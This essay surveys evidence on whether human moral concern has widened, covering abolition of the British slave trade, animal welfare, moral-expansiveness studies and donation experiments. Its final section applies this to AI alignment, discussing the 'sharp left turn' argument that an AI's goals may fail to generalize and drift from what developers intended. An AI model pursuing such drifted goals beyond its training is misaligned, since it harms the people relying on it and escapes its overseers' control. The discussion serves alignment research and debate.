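In the late 18th century, Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade. Twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787 to end it. By the end of 1788, Parliament had received 183 petitions (New Internationalist, *Anti-slavery pioneers*, 2007), and most signers could not vote. A petition from Manchester had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population (Discovering Bristol, *Legislation in Parliament*). In 1792, about 400,000 people signed 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland (National Library of Scotland). Planters, merchants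 and shipowners petitioned in defense of the trade.

Campaigners also asked people to stop buying sugar grown by enslaved people. Rendell's *Slave sugar and the boycott of 1791* quotes a pamphlet by William Fox that sold 70,000 copies: "If we purchase the commodity we participate in the crime." Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. The size of the boycott is uncertain. New Internationalist reports 300,000 participants, while Rendell reports over 300,000 families. Both say sales fell by a third, but this figure seems to come from grocers' reports.

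The boycott shows that large numbers of people can see a moral problem in harm that many buyers jointly do to strangers overseas, which Jamieson doubts. But campaigners helped them by providing vivid descriptions and pictures of slave ships, and sugar was easier to give up than fossil fuels are today.

The petitions didn't bring quick success. The House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. In 1792 it voted to end the trade gradually, as Home Secretary Henry Dundas had proposed. Mullen (2021) calls him a "great delayer" in *Henry Dundas*, while his defenders think immediate abolition could not have passed. The House of Lords then stalled even the gradual plan. Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and mass petitions from working people began to alarm the government.

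Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed a law to free some 800,000 people in British colonies, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but traders from other countries shipped roughly 3 million more Africans across the Atlantic after that. The Royal Navy patrolled the West African coast for decades and freed about 150,000 people. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain lost more than 5,000 lives suppressing the trade, and that the effort cost an average of nearly 2 percent of its national income every year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024.

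### Why historians disagree about abolition

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was becoming less profitable and industrialists no longer needed it. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave colonies had accounted for a larger share of British trade just before 1807 than in earlier decades. Kaufmann and Pape also point out that sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4 percent of national income in 1805–1806. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez likewise rejects the idea that the trade died out on its own and thinks people ended it because they had come to see it as an unconscionable violation of human rights.

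Some evidence about motives comes from Parliament. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of votes on whether to end the expensive naval patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade best explained support for the patrols. However, these votes came well after 1807. By then Britain's own planters could no longer import slaves and had a reason to want their foreign competitors cut off too. The votes are therefore better evidence about why Britain kept up the patrols than about why it banned the trade.

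Abolitionists could have had moral motives without being moved by concern for all people. Kaufmann and Pape think the most committed abolitionists were religious Protestants who wanted above all to cleanse their own society of sin, and who gained influence because governments needed their votes. The historians Linda Colley and Christopher Brown emphasize national pride, since opposing slavery let the British see themselves as the true defenders of liberty after they lost the American colonies in 1783. On both accounts, concern for one's own group helped produce a great benefit for outsiders.

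Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. A revolt that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence in 1804. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and Parliament passed the emancipation law less than two years later. The rebellion probably convinced some politicians that slavery had become too dangerous to keep. But neither revolt can explain the petitions of 1788, which came earlier.

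Much of the disagreement comes from treating several decisions, made over half a century, as a single event. It is hard to explain the early petitions and the boycott without moral and religious conviction, because the people who took part had little to gain. Conviction explains less about the timing of the laws, which also depended on war, elections and revolts.

### Animals: better laws and far more killing

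Britain made it an offense to mistreat cattle, horses and sheep in 1822 and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835. The European Union recognized animals as sentient beings in a treaty signed in 1997, and since 2012 it has banned the barest cages for hens. A 2022 British law requires an official committee to consider how government policy affects sentient animals, including crabs and octopuses.

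Attitudes toward animals have also shifted somewhat. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25 percent in 2008 to 32 percent in 2015. But the share who called themselves vegetarian fell from 6 percent in 1999 to 4 percent in 2023.

Meanwhile, the number of animals killed for food has risen sharply. Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization imply that people slaughtered about 8 billion land animals in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, about nine in ten of them chickens. The number per person has risen from fewer than three to about ten. Alison Mood and her colleagues estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

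These numbers overstate the growth in meat eating. It takes well over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one steer, so replacing beef with chicken greatly increases the number of deaths. By weight, meat production grew about fivefold. But chickens also came to grow much faster. When Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. Such rapid growth often damages the birds' legs and hearts.

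One reply is that farm animals were never inside the moral circle, so industrial farming didn't push them out. People who enjoyed bull-baiting would presumably have built factory farms if they had known how. That may be right about attitudes, but treatment has still become worse for most of the animals people use. Animal welfare laws also have large gaps; the US law on humane slaughter, for example, doesn't cover poultry.

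People may not notice the conflict between what they believe and what they buy. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, which advocates a wider moral circle, 75 percent of American adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99 percent of US farm animals live in factory farms. Eating meat may also influence how much people care. Faunalytics' *Circles Of Compassion* reports that people express less moral concern for animals when they are about to eat meat.

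### Measuring the moral circle today

The best-known measure is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, developed because earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether a being was in the circle or out of it. Respondents see 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, such as family and friends, outgroups, plants and villains. They place each one in one of four zones:

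| Zone | What it means | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern, with personal responsibility for the entity's welfare | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, with much less sense of obligation | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern and no obligation | 1 |
| Outside | Concern would be extreme or nonsensical | 0 |

Total scores range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans scored 44.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3. They gave the most concern to family and friends, followed by their own group, revered people, stigmatized people and outgroups. Intelligent animals came next, then the natural environment, simpler animals, plants and finally villains.

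In later studies, people with higher scores were more willing to put humanitarian or environmental concerns before their own interests, and they volunteered more. People with the same total can differ in important ways, though. Someone who puts ten entities in the inner circle and excludes the other twenty scores 30, and so does someone who puts all thirty on the fringes.

The scale is too new to show change over generations. If moral concern were widening, younger people might score higher than older ones, but Crimston and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and score (r = −.09). Their sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship.

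### What old books show

For longer trends, researchers analyze the language of books. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, used computer models that represent each word as a direction in space, so that words used in similar contexts point in similar directions. They chose 84 words for people, animals and parts of nature, such as "sister", "beggar", "dog" and "river". For each word and each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they calculated

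concern score = average similarity to words like "care" − average similarity to words like "neglect".

For example, using invented numbers, if "beggar" had an average similarity of 0.20 to the first group and 0.15 to the second, its score would be 0.05. Scores rose modestly over the whole period, and they rose more for marginalized people than for family members and ingroups. Overall, though, scores for the most and least favored words rose by about the same amount. Concern may therefore have grown for nearly everyone, and grown more for some people who had received little of it.

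Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, reached a very different result from about 15 million books in six languages. He classed words about care and fairness as universal and words about loyalty and authority as communal, then subtracted the communal share of all words from the universal share. In American English, universal words fell from 0.39 percent of all words in the first decade of the 19th century to 0.33 percent in the last decade of the 20th, while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 percent. The difference therefore fell from −0.26 to −0.39 percentage points. It fell in all six languages over the two centuries, although it rose again in at least four of them after about 1950.

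Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, found a similar mixture in English. Words about group loyalty became steadily more common over the 20th century, and words about suffering and care rose sharply after 1980.

These results are compatible because Leach and colleagues measured which beings writers associated with concern, while Jetter measured how often writers used moral words at all. A planter defending his "rights" as an owner would add to Jetter's universal count. Some of Jetter's most frequent words are also ambiguous, such as the French *droit* and the German *Recht*, which can mean "law" as well as "right". Leach and colleagues' method can miss concern, because a reformer who complains that society neglects beggars makes "beggar" look like a target of indifference. Both methods also depend on who wrote books and which books survived, so neither is good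 evidence of what most people felt.

### What the widening story leaves out

Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the story of widening moral concern seems convincing because people count the gains and forget the losses. Ancient Greeks took the wishes of gods seriously in politics, and many societies protected sacred animals. Families tended their ancestors' graves and held land in trust for the dead and the unborn. Modern people mostly ignore these claims, and when a being loses its moral standing, they tend to say that it never had any interests or never existed.

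An obvious reply is that people who stop believing in gods haven't become less caring. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that people who don't execute witches because they don't believe in them are no more humane than people who stop setting mousetraps because they think the mice have gone. By this reasoning, if ending witch executions doesn't count as a moral gain, then abandoning gods doesn't count as a loss. Gwern replies that most people still say they believe in a god but act as though its wishes hardly mattered.

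Disbelief can't explain the treatment of prisoners. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and another writer's estimate that at least 50,000 men are in solitary confinement on any given day. Other groups have gained and lost protection more than once. Judicial torture declined and returned several times in Europe and China. Early Roman law required fathers to kill badly deformed newborns, while later law forbade infanticide, and the status of fetuses is still disputed. Jews in Germany had gained equal legal rights by 1871 and lost their citizenship in 1935, which fits Buchanan and Powell's view that inclusion can be reversed.

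Defenders of the thesis that moral concern has widened can narrow it to beings that can feel. The narrower thesis still covers prisoners and chickens, and it excludes gods, graves and perhaps early fetuses. But it also excludes some celebrated gains, such as New Zealand's decision to treat the Whanganui River as a legal person. It is easier to test, but someone who thinks sacred places or the dead matter for their own sake would say that its defenders are counting only the changes they already approve of. In a fair test, researchers would choose the beings before looking at how each had fared.

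The image of a circle is also misleading because it implies that anyone who cares about a distant kind of being cares at least as much about every nearer kind. Yet Crimston and colleagues' respondents ranked some humans below plants, and many people love dogs and eat pigs. Nazi Germany passed a strict animal protection law in 1933. Even concern for one kind of animal can have several parts, and *Speciesism in everyday language* found that texts express similar concern for pets and humans but do not assign them similar value. Defenders of the image can answer that the circle describes an average, and that the average order is fairly regular. But if individuals and societies often depart from that order, knowing that one group has gained concern does little to predict which group will gain it next.

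### How far one psychology can stretch

British opinion about the slave trade changed within a single lifetime, too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Some people changed their own minds, including John Newton, who captained slave ships until 1754 and published a pamphlet against the trade in 1788. Evolved human psychology can therefore support both slavery and its abolition, just as it can support a Roman duty to kill some infants and a modern duty to save them.

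Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that evolution constrains moral norms only loosely. People enforce rules that serve what they see as their interests, and the balance of power among groups largely determines which rules prevail. He attributes the modern spread of liberal values to self-interest and to growing prosperity and peace, which make it easier to empathize with others. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks instead that societies are converging on liberal values because those values are objectively correct. Cofnas replies that the convergence would have happened whether or not the values were correct. Even if he is right about the causes, someone can still judge the abolition of slavery an improvement by the principle that equal lives deserve equal weight.

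Cofnas expects norms that frustrate people's evolved impulses to be less stable. Parents' attachment to their own children is a good candidate for such an impulse. Family and friends came first on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, with very little disagreement, and family words had the highest average concern scores in the books Leach and colleagues analyzed. In the 20th century, children in most Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements) slept in shared houses away from their parents. Many parents came to object, and by the end of the 1990s nearly all the kibbutzim had moved the children home. Economic trouble had weakened the communal system by then, so parental attachment may not have been the only cause. Still, the practice had lasted several generations.

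## Whether reasoning extends concern

Singer thought moral concern had widened largely because people can reason, while Cofnas credits self-interest, prosperity and peace. If Singer is right, a good argument should sometimes make people care about beings they had ignored, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.

### Giving reasons to other people

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer argues that reasoning can extend people's concern beyond their own group. Suppose a hunter wants the largest share of the meat. Saying that he would enjoy it won't persuade the others, so he has to offer a reason they could accept, such as that whoever makes the kill should get the most. That reason commits him to taking less when somebody else makes the kill. People who often argue like this get used to treating their own interests as no more important than those of others in the group. They may then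 notice that their group is only one among many and ask why its interests should count for more. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

The step from concern for one's own group to concern for everyone is the weakest in the argument that reasoning extends concern. A hunter arguing for a rule about sharing has to satisfy only the people he is arguing with, and "we share with those who share with us" may satisfy them all while leaving out everyone else. A rule that lets everyone put their own group first is even impartial in a sense, since it gives foreigners the same permission. Singer would accept such a rule only if it worked out best for everyone affected, but someone who doesn't already care about everyone has little reason to apply that test. Human outsiders can argue for themselves, as the formerly enslaved writer Olaudah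 Equiano did in Britain, but pigs can't.

### From a dog to a pig

In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described a more modest kind of reasoning, which needs no general principle. When someone judges two similar cases differently, and she or another person notices, she looks for a morally relevant difference between the cases. If she can't find one, she feels pressure to change one of the judgments.

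Suppose Ruth thinks it's wrong to keep a dog for months in a crate too narrow to turn around in. Many farms keep sows in crates like that for most of a pregnancy, which lasts nearly four months, and Ruth has never objected. A friend asks her what the difference is.

Ruth looks for a difference between dogs and pigs that would make it wrong to crate a dog but not a sow. She first says that people love dogs. Her friend asks about a stray that nobody loves, and Ruth thinks it would be wrong to crate the stray too, so love can't be what matters. She then says that pigs are raised for food, but she would also object to crating a dog bred for meat. Next she suggests that people have bred dogs to trust them, so mistreating a dog is a betrayal. This covers the stray and the dog bred for meat, but it doesn't explain why she would object to crating a wolf. Ruth can't think of another difference, so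 she decides that crating the sow is wrong as well.

Ruth's reactions to the stray and the wolf are intuitions, so feelings are involved throughout. Through reasoning, she applies those intuitions to an animal she hadn't thought about. She could also have stopped earlier. Someone who sincerely thinks betrayal is what matters, and doesn't mind about the wolf, is consistent and owes the sow nothing.

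### Consistency with less concern

Ruth could also have made her judgments consistent by deciding that there was nothing wrong with crating the dog. Consistency requires her to treat the two animals alike but doesn't determine which judgment she should give up.

People have used the same reasoning to argue against extending concern. In 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor parodied Mary Wollstonecraft's recent defense of women's rights, claiming that her arguments would give animals rights too. He expected readers to find this absurd and reject her conclusion. Singer began *Animal Liberation* (1975) with Taylor's parody, then argued that animals' interests do deserve equal consideration. In the 1850s, the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh removed an inconsistency in the defense of slavery by recommending slavery for white laborers too. Singer compared humans and animals with similar mental abilities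 and concluded from this that killing a newborn is less wrong in itself than killing an older person.

After a lesson about identified victims, donors gave less to Rokia and no more to anyone else, so they also became more consistent by becoming less generous. Reasoning about consistency therefore extends concern only when people hold the more generous judgment more firmly. Most people are probably surer of their judgment about the dog than of their judgment about the sow, but someone who raises pigs for a living may not be.

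### Reasons that come after the judgment

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral reasoning seldom works as Singer supposes. In his view, a quick feeling usually produces the judgment, and people then look for reasons to support it, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. They rarely change their minds by reflecting alone, and more often do so because someone describes a case in a way that arouses a new feeling, or because most people want to agree with their friends.

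Some of his evidence came from interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many students condemned them for reasons the story had ruled out, and kept condemning them after running out of reasons. In 2015, Edward Royzman and his colleagues found that many participants didn't believe the pair would escape harm, so those participants did have a reason, even if the interviewer didn't accept it.

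On Haidt's view, Ruth would probably have settled for the first difference that came to mind. If she did change her mind about the sow, it might have been because her friend disapproved. Campbell and Kumar also think conversation is important, so evidence that people influence one another doesn't decide between the two accounts. A better test is whether good reasons persuade people more than bad ones, as they should if people respond to reasons.

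### Arguments for giving to strangers

*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020), which Singer co-authored, tested a version of his best-known argument. According to the argument, almost everyone would save a child drowning in a shallow pond, and distant children's lives matter just as much, so people should use some of the money they would spend on luxuries to save them. The researchers added that people neglect distant children because humans evolved in small groups that were suspicious of outsiders, though that history is disputed.

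They recruited 1,260 Americans and analyzed the answers of the 975 who passed attention checks. Each participant had a chance of winning $100 and said how much of it they would give to a charity for poor children. Some read the argument, some saw a picture of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped, some got both, and a control group got neither.

| What participants read | Average gift out of $100 |
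|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Aisha | $45.51 |
| Argument, then Aisha | $47.40 |
| Aisha, then argument | $43.94 |

The argument raised gifts by about $6. This increase is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an increase but not a decrease. That test is reasonable because the researchers had predicted an increase, but the result is still weak. Both appeals also opened with the same paragraph about malnutrition, disease and the agencies that know how to prevent them. The control group didn't read that paragraph, so it may explain part of the increase. People who read the argument were also about as upset as those who saw Aisha, and both groups were more upset than the control group.

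In an experiment with more than 900 people, Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) found that a story about a family rescued from slavery increased giving, but a Singer-style argument had no detectable effect. Across four such experiments, every version with a story increased gifts (by about $1 out of a possible $10), but only some of the arguments did.

Researchers have since compared many short arguments for giving. Arguments that mentioned the luck of being born in one country rather than another raised an average of $3.43, about the same as the $3.41 raised by the others. If impartial reasoning moves people, the arguments about luck should have done especially well. Appeals to the donor's own interest raised $3.22, compared with $3.49 for other arguments. People may therefore prefer a moral reason to a selfish one without being moved by impartiality in particular.

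Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, came closer to testing whether the quality of a reason matters. In the first of three preregistered experiments, participants could donate to a program that gives cash to poor people. A recipient's story raised donations the most, but a Singer-style argument and figures from an evaluation of the program also raised them above the control group's. The researchers later varied the figures, so that some participants read that the program had large benefits and others that it had barely any. Both groups gave about the same amount. Participants apparently took the figures as a sign that somebody had checked the program, or that it was a serious one, and hardly any used them to work out how much good a donation would do.

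Haidt would expect this result, but it concerns numbers, which people often ignore when they see them alone. People might find it easier to tell that an argument about the drowning child is bad than that a cash program's benefit is small.

### Students who discussed eating meat

Changing what one eats takes more effort than ticking a box about money one may never win. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) followed students in three introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. All of them read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, and then discussed it in class. About half the discussion groups also watched an 11-minute film with footage from such farms.

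Of the 730 students who attended, 113 used their student cards to buy food on campus, which let the researchers see what they bought. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30 | 21 |
| Article and discussion only | 30 | 25 |
| 226 students not in these courses | 31 | 30 |

The fall in meat purchases among students who hadn't seen the film was barely significant (p = 0.047), and among purchases of $4.99 or more, which were more likely to be full meals, it could easily be due to chance. Their opinions changed just as much as those of students who had seen the film. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 56 percent among those who hadn't seen it and from 35 to 51 percent among those who had. An earlier experiment with 1,143 students makes the effect on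 purchases more believable. Meat fell from 28 to 25 percent of purchases among students who discussed eating meat, but did not fall among students who discussed charity.

These results support the views of Singer and of Campbell and Kumar more than the donation experiments do, because students read an argument, discussed it and then behaved a little differently when nobody from the class was asking. The teaching assistants' diets don't seem to explain the change, since students with vegetarian and meat-eating assistants cut back on meat by similar amounts.

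Other students had a more obvious influence. At the end of class, everyone could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. 39 percent did, but the share ranged from 5 percent in one discussion group to 79 percent in another. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. All the groups had read the same article, so such large differences were probably due largely to what happened in each group.

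Agreeing with the conclusion also made only a modest difference. Among students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, 20 percent of later purchases contained meat, compared with 26 percent among the rest. The change may not last, either. After Andrew Jalil and his colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and on health, meat fell from 58 to 54 percent of their purchases, then returned to about its old level by the end of the year. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on giving to charity, answering students' emails and stealing library books, and found that the ethicists behaved no better.

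### Which arguments change public opinion

Even if arguments seldom change anyone's mind, they could change a society's norms over decades. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) explains how, using a model in which people on opposite sides of an issue meet at random and occasionally persuade one another. In the model, nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but only conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity.

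Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly divided over gay marriage, and that everyone hears one argument about it a year. Of the 500 liberals who oppose it, 250 hear an argument for it, typically about fairness, and 10 percent of them, or 25, change their minds. Of the 500 liberals who support it, 250 hear an argument against it, typically about purity, and only 6 percent, or 15, change theirs. Support among liberals rises to 510. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so 25 of them switch each way. The next year, supporters outnumber opponents by 1,010 to 990, so conservatives hear slightly more arguments in favor, and support begins to rise among them too.

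*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) describes a 2019 test of this theory by Strimling and colleagues, who used 44 years of polls on 74 moral issues. The degree to which arguments about harm and fairness favored one side explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. In the later study of 33 issues and 94 societies, such arguments again predicted the direction of change. Jansson and Strimling also gave 375 people short arguments on nine issues. As the theory requires, arguments about harm and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity swayed conservatives.

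The experiment shows that arguments can move individuals a little, but the polls can't show that arguments caused the changes of the last half century. Opinion about gay marriage might have moved because more people found out that they had gay friends and relatives, and appealing to fairness might be the natural way to defend what they had come to feel. Strimling and colleagues reply that intuition alone would not push opinion in one direction rather than the other. But having gay friends or relatives does push opinion in much the same direction as arguments about fairness would.

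Many of the issues also have little to do with the size of the moral circle. People can drop the rule against sex before marriage, for example, without starting to care about anyone they had previously ignored.

### Believing that a charity works

Researchers who study giving often contrast empathy with concern for effectiveness, meaning how much good a gift does. In *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (2026), Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined 416 results from 124 papers covering 74,797 participants. Giving correlated with empathy at r = .25 and with effectiveness at r = .34, so effectiveness seemed to matter at least as much as empathy.

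In studies that measured people's views about effectiveness, the correlation with giving was .42, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in giving. In studies that manipulated effectiveness, for example by telling only some participants that a charity achieved a great deal, the correlation was .03, which accounts for about a tenth of 1 percent.

A correlation of .42 could arise because believing in a charity's effectiveness makes people give, because people who have already given come to believe in the charity, or because people who like a charity for some other reason both give more and think better of its work. Only the manipulations can separate these possibilities, because the researchers decide which participants receive which information. The results suggest that the belief itself usually has little effect on giving. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −.10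 to .17, so a modest effect is still possible, and a sentence in a survey may be too weak to change what someone believes about a charity.

Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists but "give like empathic ones." Another meta-analysis found that telling people to imagine a victim's feelings did not significantly increase their concern compared with giving no instructions, while telling them to stay objective reduced it. An experiment that compares these two instructions may therefore show the effect of suppressing empathy rather than increasing it.

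Neither meta-analysis tests Singer's claim directly. A donor can compare charities carefully but care only about people in her own town, and someone who accepts the pond argument may never ask which charity works best.

### Effective altruists and organ donors

Researchers can also look for the sources of impartial concern by studying people who have an unusual amount of it. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 ordinary adults. Effective altruists are members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. They reported giving away an average of 15.6 percent of their income, compared with 10.5 percent for the organ donors and 3.7 percent for the ordinary adults.

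Effective altruists did better than ordinary adults on tests of reasoning, and organ donors scored higher on most measures of empathy. Law and colleagues then tested whether each ability predicted helping within each group, after adjusting for the other. In all three groups, people with more empathy were more likely to say that closeness shouldn't decide whom they help. Better reasoning predicted this view only among effective altruists. But among both effective altruists and ordinary adults, better reasoners approved more of people who help distant strangers when that does more good than helping someone close. Both abilities predicted choosing an effective charity over an ineffective one among effective altruists and organ donors, but not significantly among ordinary adults.

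About two of the 42 associations would be significant by chance even if neither ability mattered, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result. That pattern counts against the view that empathy mainly makes us partial, because higher overall empathy never went with significantly less impartial or less generous helping.

The study can't show that reasoning made anyone impartial. A movement that recruits people through arguments will attract people who enjoy arguments, whatever first made them care about strangers. The tests also measured reasoning ability, not whether people had reasoned their way to giving. The organ donors are evidence that people don't need unusual reasoning skill to be impartial. They did worse than ordinary adults on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, although they did better on another set of reasoning problems.

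Among effective altruists and ordinary adults, better reasoners tended to donate a smaller share of their income, perhaps because they thought more about what else the money could do. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have more influence on where people give than on how much. If so, an argument like Singer's would have the most effect on people who already want to help someone but haven't decided whom.

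## What the human case implies for the values of AI systems

Developers train an AI system on a limited set of examples, and people then use it in situations the developers never planned for. A central problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, is whether the system's good behavior will carry over to those situations. Both optimists and pessimists about alignment cite humans as a precedent, because people also carry motives and habits into situations unlike those that formed them.

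### Three processes in the human case

People who cite this precedent may have any of three processes in mind.

| Process | What does the training | Objective | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection produces human motives | Differences in survival and reproduction over many generations | Fitness | From forager camps to modern cities |
| Rewards and upbringing produce an adult's values | Learning within one lifetime | The brain's reward signals, or what parents hope for | From childhood to independence |
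| A person extends existing values to a new situation | Cases on which she already has settled judgments | The answer she would endorse on reflection, if there is one | From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones |

A language model is a network with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first adjust these so that the model predicts text well, then adjust them further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that do well on automatic checks. Writers compare this training with natural selection or with upbringing. A finished model answering a question unlike any in its training is more like a person applying her values to a new case.

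Evidence about one process may not apply to another. People's use of contraception shows that they don't pursue fitness for its own sake, but it isn't evidence of whether children keep the values their parents teach them.

### The argument from natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the best-known pessimistic argument in 2022. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

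Arguments that apply the human case to AI start from the fact that natural selection selected our ancestors for one thing, fitness, but didn't make them care about it. Our ancestors wanted food, sex and company, and acting on those wants usually served fitness in the ancestral setting. When people eventually understood fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They used their new knowledge to get more of what they already wanted, and to have sex without having children.

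Yudkowsky writes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He reasons that someone with a false belief makes bad predictions, whether about caribou or rockets, and can learn from them, but nothing similar corrects a goal that produces good behavior in training and bad behavior elsewhere. Soares points out that people reached the Moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. Their abilities had extended far beyond the problems that shaped them, while their behavior had lost much of its connection to fitness. Soares fears that an AI system will go through a similar change, which he calls a sharp left turn.

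The claim that natural selection failed to produce people who want genetic fitness is well supported. Hardly anyone tries to maximize their number of descendants, and many people who could afford more children choose not to have them. But this is a single case, and its relevance to AI depends on why selection failed. AI training has the same problem if any training process can produce several different goals that fit its examples equally well, but it may not if selection failed because of something peculiar to genes.

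### What was peculiar about evolution

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks humans didn't come to value genetic fitness for reasons specific to evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could want it, and selection can't favor a trait that nobody has. A language model learns from text full of discussions of honesty and harm, so developers can reward behavior that depends on those concepts. Selection also affected values only indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that produces the behavior.

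Pope also rejects the idea that people were trained in the Pleistocene and are now deployed in the modern world. Each person learns from birth in the world she lives in, so comparing her with a forager is like comparing two systems trained on different data, rather than one system before and after a shift. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats modern people as foragers in a new setting. It is less convincing for responses that depend closely on genes, such as a taste for sugar, because those formed under earlier conditions. For most moral responses, researchers don't know how much people inherit and how much they learn.

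Soares's argument also relies on the speed with which human abilities grew, which Pope attributes to culture. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments a second. In 20 years it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments.

Before culture, almost everything an individual learned was lost when it died, and only selection carried improvements from one generation to the next. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, each generation inherits the equivalent of about 126,000 adjustments, compared with a single step of selection. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls the learning that used to be lost "slack", and Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable slack to use.

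His figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a species' genes. He also accepts that AI could improve quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research. He offers the calculation as a reply to the claim that evolution gives us reason to expect a sudden jump in ability. It doesn't show what would happen to a system's goals if such a jump occurred.

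### Upbringing as a closer comparison

Pope thinks we can learn more about AI from how individual people acquire values than from human evolution. Billions of people have acquired values, and researchers can observe them, whereas our species evolved only once. In 2022 he roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 percent of our evidence about how training shapes goals, and evolution 4 percent. He later gave much more weight to experiments on AI systems.

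He observes that people's values usually have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't get rid of all dogs if she became very powerful. But people don't simply maximize reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a member of their family.

That refusal is good for the family but less clearly good for AI developers, because it shows that a learner can come to value something other than the reward that trained it. Developers want a system to value what the reward stands for, such as giving honest answers, rather than the reward itself. People often acquire values in this way, but the button example doesn't show that a teacher can choose which values a learner acquires.

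Parents have tried to choose their children's values, with mixed success. Twin and adoption studies usually find that growing up in the same home makes children only slightly more alike in adult personality, though it has more influence on their religion, at least while they are young. Children also have evolved dispositions, such as attachment to the people who care for them. If an ordinary upbringing usually produces decent adults, that may be partly because natural selection supplied such dispositions, which AI developers would have to supply themselves.

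To support their case with human evidence, optimists would have to show that people who were taught certain values usually keep them when unsupervised and when they have gained powers their teachers never imagined. Pessimists would need more than the example of contraception. They would have to find values that seemed dependable until people became more capable, and show that whatever made those values fail also operates in AI training.

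Both sides could cite the British slave trade. Opinion about it changed within a lifetime, which fits Pope's view that people's values depend heavily on what they learn. But many merchants who profited from the trade must have been kind to their own families and honest with their customers. Anyone who judged them only by that conduct would have badly mispredicted how they treated Africans.

### How closely people supervise

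Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and offers another. He imagines a designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans' circumstances and then stays away for 100,000 years. Ev returns to find people doing and wanting many things that nobody had planned.

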